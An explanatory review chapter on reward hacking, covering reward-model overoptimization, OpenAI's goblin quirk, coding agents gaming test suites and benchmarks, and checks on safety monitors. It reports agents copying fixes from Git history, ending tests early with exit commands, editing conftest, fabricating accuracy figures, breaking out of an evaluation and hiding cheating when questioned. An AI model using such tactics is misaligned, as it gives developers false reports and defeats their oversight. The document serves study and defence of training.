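The gold-model experiments show when optimization goes too far, but not what a flaw looks like without a gold model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a flaw in its commercial models. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

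The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced them to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. OpenAI had trained it with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. The investigators compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned them. OpenAI does not explain why these answers scored higher.

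A small difference in reward can greatly change how often an answer appears. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Aouad and colleagues also simulated, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here *r* is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If β is 10 and mentioning a goblin adds 0.3 to the reward of an otherwise equal answer, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 would then appear in about one in 50.

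The reward can therefore guide training to a flaw without a crash, even if exploiting the flaw doesn't produce a very high score. If a behavior earns slightly more reward than the alternatives on average, it becomes more common, which gives it more chances to earn reward.

OpenAI applied the reward that had produced the goblin mentions only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. Some of the model's answers then became examples that later models were trained to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

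OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them. Repairing the grader was not enough because the habit was already in the policy and in the data for its successor.

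OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that cause a drop in a test score or a spike in a training metric. People noticed the goblins because the word is conspicuous. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident claims might produce an equally strong habit that is harder to notice.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this case as an example of reward hacking. It is a mild example, because the designers had asked for playful language and a single goblin in an answer did little harm. OpenAI gives no measurements showing that the answers became less useful. The evidence is stronger on how a quirk arises and persists in training than on how much damage it does.

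### Whether human feedback can keep pace

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model before the policy has moved too far. Some AI safety researchers think this makes the flaws of reward models fairly harmless, because a reward model needs to be accurate only about the answers that the current policy gives. If the policy begins to exploit a flaw, people see the bad answers and mark them down, and developers train the reward model on those ratings. Flaws that the policy never reaches don't matter, because developers release the policy and not the reward model. On this view, a fragile reward model requires extra human labour, which companies have a commercial reason to reduce.

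FAR.AI disagrees in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It accepts that human corrections help but sees a significant risk that the policy will exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. The policy may also learn to trick those people. FAR.AI adds that the labour could be prohibitive if each correction covers only one variety of exploit, much as retraining KataGo on one kind of ring left it open to others. It expects the problem to be worst when developers want superhuman abilities, since these probably take much more training.

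The disagreement is largely about rates. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, *d*, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose a reward model is reliable up to *d* = 2 from the policy whose answers it learned from, and training covers that distance in 200 steps. A run of 10,000 steps then needs about 50 reward model updates, or 100,000 human judgements at 2,000 comparisons per update. These figures are illustrative, but developers could measure the real ones.

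Gao and colleagues also worked out what updating should achieve. If developers divide a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the curve for reinforcement learning becomes

R = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

The extra gain is *b* *d* log *k*, assuming that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, *k* rounds would yield *k* times the gain of one round if every round continued to its own peak. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

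*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the true score fell below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, the true score stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between it and the learned reward model's score had narrowed. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. But the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every variant tested.

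Restarting the policy from the original model each round worked best, although this discarded what the policy had learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. They attribute this to long optimization, which had made the policy's answers less varied and so gave later training fewer different answers to learn from. This weakens the case for online updating, because a late correction may improve the reward model without undoing what the policy has already learned.

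Reward models can be updated much faster where a computer can provide the corrections. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with known answers. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from about 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward climbed towards its maximum of 1. When they updated the reward model at every step, accuracy stayed at about 58%.

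The updates relied on a rule-based checker that compares final answers. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of correct answers, often missing the others because of unusual formatting. Hong and colleagues used accepted answers as good examples and had another model turn them into wrong answers as bad examples. The experiment supports the claim that a reward model can stay accurate enough if corrections keep pace, but it doesn't show that people could keep pace on tasks without such a checker.

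Developers can also look for flaws before ordinary training finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a separate policy to produce poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then adding those answers to the reward model's training data. This resembles fuzzing because the search targets flaws and the defender receives the results. The method found weaknesses even in a 340-billion-parameter reward model, and the retrained reward models made later training more stable.

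All these remedies depend on someone or something recognizing a bad answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a policy and its grader adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem because their gold model was correct by definition. People make mistakes, and collecting more of their judgements will not correct an error they make consistently. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

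The goblins would have been hard to correct this way for a different reason. The problem was how often they appeared across many conversations, so a person comparing two answers would have had little reason to mark one down for a single charming goblin.

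## Test suites that grade coding agents

Developers who train coding agents often don't need a learned grader, because they can grade the agent's code by running tests on it. The grader is then ordinary software that normally gives the same result for the same code and stays fixed until somebody edits it, so a flaw in it is about as reproducible as most bugs OSS-Fuzz finds. But unlike fuzzing, training searches for code that passes the tests rather than for flaws in them.

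### How passing tests becomes a reward

Many training tasks come from real bug fixes in open-source software. The task's designer takes a project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug. The agent gets the bug report and a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, run commands and edit code. When the agent finishes, the grader runs a set of tests, including some that fail while the bug is present. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has the same form, but its score is used to evaluate the model, not to train it.

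*One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, distinguishes two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. In verifier exploitation, the agent changes or bypasses the tests so that a wrong solution earns the reward. In solution leakage, the agent finds the fix that the project's programmers published and copies it. Copied code is usually correct, so even a perfect test suite would accept it.

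Leakage is common because a project's folder usually includes its Git history, a record of every change, which can include changes made after the bug report. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, reports that during development models looked up the repair in that history. Models also copied the missing code from leftover build files or from a second copy of the source. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that read the change history of the ticket it had to resolve. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents downloaded the finished source code from GitHub or through Python's package installer.

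### How a rare exploit becomes common

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that occurs in the agent's training attempts. If an agent uses some exploit once in a million attempts on average, a training run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same run will almost certainly include the exploit, about ten times on average.

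How fast an exploit spreads depends on how much more reward it earns than honest work. Suppose that each training update multiplies the probability of a behaviour by e^(0.1*r*), where *r* is its average reward, and then rescales the probabilities as in the goblin example. An exploit that always passes has *r* = 1, and honest work has *r* = *h*, the share of honest attempts that succeed. Each update then multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(0.1(1 − *h*)). If honest work succeeds 20% of the time, the exploit grows from one attempt in 10,000 to half of all attempts in about 115 updates. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, this takes about 920 updates, and if it always succeeds, the exploit never spreads. Real training is noisier, and an exploit that turns up once may disappear by chance. The calculation still shows why hard tasks favour exploits, and why deterministic graders, which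 pass a working exploit every time, do too.

*SWE-Master* (2026) offers some evidence that an exploit needs this reinforcement. Its developers saw their model try to retrieve published fixes with Git commands, so they intercepted these attempts throughout training and returned a warning. When they later removed the restriction, the model scored slightly worse. They suggest that it used the exploit badly because it had never practised it, and so did worse than when it tried to solve the problem itself. This was one model and one kind of exploit, but it suggests that closing a leak before training is more useful than closing it afterwards.

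### Whether training finds exploits that the model does not know

A coding agent starts training with a great deal of knowledge about software, including the tools that run tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied how adding to that knowledge affects training. It first trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on synthetic documents about the environment that would run and test their code. It then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using instructions that did not mention reward hacking.

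All four models began to game the tests. Two mostly used an exit command, which can end a program and report success before any test fails. A third mostly used conftest, a file that Python's standard testing tool loads automatically and that can change how the tool reports results. The smallest model started using the exit command later and used it less. When the instructions instead described the exploits and prohibited them, the models gamed the tests later and less, but did not stop.

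Because the models had learned about the environment from the documents, this experiment mainly tests whether training keeps an exploit that is easy to find, and is weaker evidence of whether training would have discovered one. EleutherAI had difficulty producing reward hacking in similar-sized models, which suggests that exploits can be hard to discover without such help.

Learning to game tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's production training in which a model that learned to game coding environments also showed deception and behaviour resembling sabotage in some other evaluations.

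Larger models provide better evidence of discovery. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba, was trained in environments that its developers knew could leak later changes through Git. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), many new forms of reward hacking emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The agent reconnected its local copy of a project to GitHub, cloned the project again or downloaded its history with other tools. Nobody had written documents to teach it these methods, but each takes only a few everyday commands, which its training data surely included. The model therefore only had to try familiar commands in a new setting and be rewarded when they worked.

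The models' prior knowledge therefore weakens the objection that training can reach a flaw only by stumbling on it. A more capable model will try more kinds of exploit before any reward pushes it towards them. Training can also make a model more attentive to what earns reward. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, mentions an experiment that implanted beliefs about what graders reward. In the experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tracked its grader more and more over a run of reinforcement learning.

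### Agents that reason about the grader

A fuzzer that has to produce four particular bytes must guess them or use coverage feedback to find them one at a time, whereas an agent that can read the checker's source code can write all four on the first attempt. Many coding agents write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can see this happening.

Rogero quotes such reasoning from OpenAI models during training. In one passage, the model infers that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns. It writes "Let's hack" and plans to report success immediately when the input is empty, without running the simulation that the task requires.

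*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives examples from finished models. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's code searched the grader's memory for that answer and returned it, and also disabled the mechanism the grader needed to measure running time. In another task, o3 redefined what "equal" means so that any comparison with its output came out true.

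One of the agents that Thaman tested had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. The agent read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Among models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification of this sort. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

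Access to the grader probably makes reward hacking much more common. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, but it was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different, so it can't attribute the whole gap to access.

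When asked, the models often answer that their actions go against what the user wants. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. METR also saw o3 write code to read a programming contest's answers from a sandbox that contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit carried over from training, where such answers may sometimes have been available.

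An agent looking for a way to pass a test may act outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

### Rates from finished models

Most published rates of gaming come from evaluations of finished models, in which passing a test earns the model no reward. METR distinguishes these evaluations from training in a footnote, and treats gaming in them as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the behavior over to similar tasks. A capable model might also find an exploit during the evaluation because it was told to make the tests pass. The rates measure what a model does after training, and alone they don't show how training produced that behavior.

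They also depend heavily on the test's design. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written description of the task. Some tasks have one expected result changed, such as requiring a function to return 5 where the description implies 4. Others have a second test that conflicts with an existing one. The agents had instructions to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass is an exploit.

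OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On shorter, single-file problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of those with one changed result. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. Unlike most real tasks, none of these could be passed honestly.

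Thaman's benchmark tests whether models use exploits when honest solutions exist. Its tasks, such as searching a large log file for certain records, also contain shortcuts like a forgotten file with the answers. Among 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts, the two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. The calculation above suggests that training would produce this pattern, since a shortcut becomes relatively more valuable as honest work becomes less likely to succeed.

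The benchmark also compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly on examples to imitate, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.6%. R1-Zero's rate was higher, with an interval of 10.0 to 18.5%. However, the models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, so reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to use exploits, or V3's examples may have taught it to work honestly.

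Thaman's smaller figures are uncertain because the stated design gives about 240 graded steps and 35 longer chains of tasks per model. A rate of 0.6% therefore amounts to one or two exploits, and some of V3's rates for single types of task, such as 0.4%, are lower than one exploit would produce in that many runs.

Agents have more opportunities to cheat in cybersecurity tasks. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 runs by 22 models for *Every Model Cheats* (2026). When agents were given no instructions about cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs, for example by finding a published solution online. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating, and one by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the gap may not be due entirely to how carefully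 people looked.

According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when the institute questioned them afterwards.

| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST | Runs by o3 with a detected exploit | 0.7% |
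| Zhong and colleagues, altered SWE-bench | Impossible tasks that GPT-5 passed | 76% and 54% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit although an honest solution existed, 13 models | 0 to 13.9% |
| Kouremetis, no instruction about cheating | Successful runs that involved cheating, 22 models | 37.1% |
| AI Security Institute | Runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat | 12.6% |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on whether cheating counts as success. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It uses such tests to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR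 did not consider either figure a robust measure of the model's abilities.

### Selecting programs by their test scores

Gaming can also arise from search without training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements, and two of its three versions kept the candidate that passed the most visible tests. These tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

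One agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. During the search, it produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned an answer worked out in advance with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search selected for the higher visible score, it kept the table and discarded the compiler, which was the better program.

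Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature of a database, and the features failed when used together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in the gap, but an honest programmer of limited skill would produce them too. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it works well for measuring how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

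More skill can make both honest work and exploits easier, which probably explains why two benchmarks seem to disagree about capable models. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps because they were better at building programs that worked as a whole. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally passed more impossible tasks, which takes ingenuity and a willingness to ignore the instructions.

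The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

### What hardening the grader achieves

NIST states that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Thaman tested the effect of such design by rerunning the benchmark in a hardened environment that hid unnecessary files, protected the grading code, checked each step and rejected malformed answers. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the agents solved hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Thaman modelled the original environment on common practice and added no deliberate weaknesses, so hardening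 many existing benchmarks could probably bring similar gains.

Other repairs have drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the normal versions. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the normal versions and blocked exploits that relied on editing the tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognised a particular test.

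Adding more tests does not reliably fix the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues made some tests of combined features visible, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler task.

Instructions have had very uneven effects. GPT-5 passed 1% of one set of impossible tasks with the strictest of four prompts, compared with 92% with a looser one. Giving agents a way to report a faulty task and stop cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. In METR's tests, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest prompt reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

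A change to the environment works whether or not the agent cooperates. If the developer deletes the later Git history, no agent can read it there, just as the rule against passing reliably ended one attack on KataGo. But the fix blocks only that route. Alibaba's team could not disconnect the sandbox from the network, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a keyword for network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After manually inspecting the agent's attempts, the team reported that it had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

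That inspection could find only what the inspectors recognised. The rule as described also wouldn't stop an agent from downloading a package's source by name through Python's installer, which agents did in *Agent Lightning*. *Agent Lightning* took a stricter approach, disabling Git altogether and allowing connections only to approved services.

Developers can also search a test suite for flaws before using it in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat a benchmark, and described it in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They gave it a list of eight recurring kinds of flaw, drawn from past incidents. This is close to fuzzing, except that the agents can read the code they attack.

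Repair looks more promising for test suites than for learned graders because developers can rerun a saved exploit to check a fix, as they do in OSS-Fuzz. Six technical reports from 2026 also describe much the same leaks, mainly through Git history and downloads of the finished code, so developers could share a list of leaks to close. But new training environments will bring new leaks, much as new code brings new bugs to the projects OSS-Fuzz tests.

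Somebody must still notice the exploit first. In METR's tests, each of two detection methods missed cases that the other found. Zhong and colleagues used language models to detect exploits, and the models caught 86 to 89% of them on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

### Whether gaming is becoming rarer

The exploits have become more sophisticated, but the evidence is mixed on whether they have become more common. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that OpenAI's models improved less. In 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any model it had tested before.

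More recent cheating rates are lower for some developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

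Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on the tracker, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each scenario variant ran only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences among the best models may therefore be due to chance, but the differences between the best and worst models are not.

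The tracker also covers more than test suites. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker's rates can't be compared directly with METR's, so they don't show how much OpenAI's models improved between June and November. But they are evidence that training capable agents doesn't always lead to frequent gaming, although METR warns that fewer visible lapses could also mean that models have learned to evade detection.

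A cheating rate that is low for users may still be high for training. If an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs went through another 100,000 training attempts with similar opportunities to cheat, about 800 attempts would contain an exploit. Whether the agent then cheated more often would depend on whether the grader rewarded those attempts.

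## Safety checks kept out of the reward

In the earlier examples of Go, reward models and test suites, a policy earned reward by getting past the safeguard. Developers can also use a check that never affects the reward. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on test results, then has a monitor, usually another language model, read some of the agent's transcripts for signs of deception. Two attempts that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one would fool the monitor and the other would not.

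Keeping safety checks out of the reward makes the search much less likely to keep a flaw, which is the third of the four steps. Under the simplified update rule used above for coding agents, the relative odds of two behaviours with the same average reward stay the same, however long training lasts. If one attempt in 10,000 fools the monitor at the start, the reward does not directly increase that share. The share may still grow as a side effect. If terse reasoning helps an agent finish its tasks and also leaves the monitor less to read, training will favour terse reasoning because it helps finish tasks, and the monitor will become less reliable.

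### Whether training is an adversary

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that ordinary training is not an adversary, so reasoning from computer security doesn't carry over to it. Attackers adapt to a defence, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. But Pope considers a training technique that produces good values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, doesn't adapt to defeat the technique.

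Pope accepts that adversaries appear once a model is in use, since some users look for prompts that make it break its rules. The model itself does not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. A badly misaligned AI would also be an adversary, but it can't sabotage the training that might have prevented it from existing. Pope therefore recommends methods that avoid creating a hostile system, and thinks methods able to withstand any hostile system are probably impossible.

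The strength of the 99% comparison depends on what the percentage counts. If 99 of every 100 training runs produce a system with good values, nothing in training searches for the one that doesn't. But if a system behaves well in 99% of situations, users will search for the other 1%, and a policy in further training will find any of those situations that earn more reward.

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, makes a similar recommendation but is more pessimistic about graders. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader without exploitable errors, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. An agent that aims at a high grade will look for plans that the grader overrates. As the agent compares more plans, the grader's errors are likely to account for more of the winning plan's grade. A more intelligent grader doesn't solve this if the agent also becomes more intelligent and knows how the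 grader works.

Turner illustrates the problem with two children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants his mother to judge that he works hard. They behave alike while the mother understands more than they do. Later, the second child learns which irrelevant things sway her judgement and puts his effort into those. Turner concludes that designers should not build agents like the second child. The argument concerns what a trained system aims at, and Turner explicitly separates it from using a grader in training, which might produce either child.

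One reply to Pope is that a search can exploit a proxy's errors without any intent. In the gold-model experiments, optimization drove the true score down although nothing in them was trying to deceive the reward model. FAR.AI likewise notes that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid process such as gradient descent. This reply is convincing for graders, because the search is rewarded for exploiting their errors, but it is much weaker for a check outside the reward, where exploiting errors brings no reward.

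Safety arguments often assume that a system lacks certain information, such as whether it is being tested or in real use. Training rewards a system for learning how its environment works, so a capable one may acquire that information simply by getting better at its tasks, which would make the assumption false. This does no harm by itself, but it matters if the system also tends to behave differently when nobody is checking. Pope's and Turner's arguments leave open whether ordinary training produces that tendency.

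### Incentive and ability to exploit a safeguard

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* ranks several approaches to alignment by how likely the main system is to exploit the helper systems that train or check it. In 2023, FAR.AI gave only a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust to attack before AI transformed society, so it assumed that the helpers would have flaws. Its ratings are subjective and depend on how able the main system would be to exploit the helpers and how much incentive it would have to do so.

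| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human supervisors, such as debates between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of recorded examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated imitation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
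| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system's ability to exploit the helper depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on how much the system knows about the helper, from a rough idea of how it works to its full parameters. The incentive is highest when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards exploiting it. Training by imitation gives little incentive, since the system only has to match the examples.

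In repeated imitation and amplification, a system trained by imitation answers harder questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones, and developers then train a new system to imitate the result. The system does better if it avoids questions that would make its copies fail, so it has little incentive to exploit them. But its knowledge of its own weaknesses would make it good at exploiting them, and one bad answer could spread to the rest.

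Auditing tools are the closest match to a check kept out of the reward. FAR.AI rates an AI system's ability to exploit them as low because the system can't practise against them by trial and error and may not know which tests to expect. Some tools also inspect the system's parameters, which it can influence only indirectly.

The incentive is medium even when an auditing tool gives no reward, for two reasons. First, a system with long-term goals and an understanding of its situation might want to pass. Second, developers act on the results, for example by stopping a training run or changing its settings. This applies even if the system has no such goals or understanding, and FAR.AI compares it to researchers who tune their models until they fit a particular test set too closely.

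### How selection puts pressure on a check

A developer who releases only models that pass a safety check is using the check to select models. Suppose that half of all training runs produce an unsafe model, and that the check catches 90% of the unsafe models and passes every safe one. Out of 100 runs, the check passes all 50 safe models and 5 of the 50 unsafe ones, so about 9% of the models that pass (5 of 55) are unsafe.

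If *u* is the share of runs that are unsafe and *m* is the share of unsafe runs that the check misses, the general formula is

P(unsafe, given that the run passed) = *um* / (*um* + 1 − *u*)

With *m* at 10%, and a developer who repeats the training until a run passes, it gives these results:

| Share of runs that are unsafe | Chance that the accepted run is unsafe | Average number of runs needed |
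|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 47% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 |

If every run is unsafe, the developer accepts an unsafe model after ten tries on average, and passing the check is no evidence that the model is safe. Even then, the check is no worse than having none. In the first row, it cuts the chance of releasing an unsafe model from 50% to 9%. But a developer could mistake a pass for 90% protection when the training method hardly ever produces a safe model.

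The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of being unsafe, and that the check has an independent 10% chance of missing each unsafe one. Real runs share data, code and graders. If one setup always produces the same kind of unsafe model, the check may catch that kind every time or miss it every time. Repeating the run then doesn't help, and the developer has to change the setup.

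An unsafe model can be more likely to pass a safety check if engineers change the training setup after a failure than if they repeat the same run. An engineer who reads the flagged transcripts will change the setup to prevent more of them, which may fix the underlying problem or may remove only the signs that the check recognises. In the second case, the next model is still unsafe but more likely to pass. The engineer has then found a way past the check by trial and error, even though the model was never rewarded for fooling it.

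This leak is usually much weaker than a reward. If a check passes a share *a* of independent runs, selecting the ones that pass can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most 1/*a*, or ten for a check that passes one run in ten. In the earlier coding example, reward raised the frequency of an exploit from one attempt in 10,000 to half of all attempts, a factor of 5,000. But the limits multiply when developers make several such decisions in a row, so three decisions that each keep one candidate in ten allow a factor of up to 1,000.

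Four failures in a row also give a developer good reason to suspect the training method. If the runs are independent, this outcome has a probability of 0.45⁴, or about 4%, when half of all runs are safe, and 0.9⁴, or about 66%, when every run is unsafe. But when every run is unsafe, a model still passes within the first four tries about a third of the time, and the developer then gets no such warning.

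### Models that act on what they think graders reward

Selection does not require the model to be aware of it. A separate danger is that a model learns to work out what is being graded in tasks where graders do supply the reward, acts accordingly, and then does the same around checks that never rewarded it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what graders reward. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

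Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could hardcode answers to pass some tests but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking and still does what its developers want, at least while it expects a competent grader. A reward-seeker is like Turner's second child, and nobody can distinguish it from the first by watching behaviour that both the grader and the developer approve of.

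Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, which presented an invented preference as fact. They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

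gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the user prefers them)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that the others shared its preference. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also have been unreliable, because models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test and chose the user's side, expecting to be graded on it.

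To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The result also shows that a measured lean towards the grader can arise without reward-seeking training.

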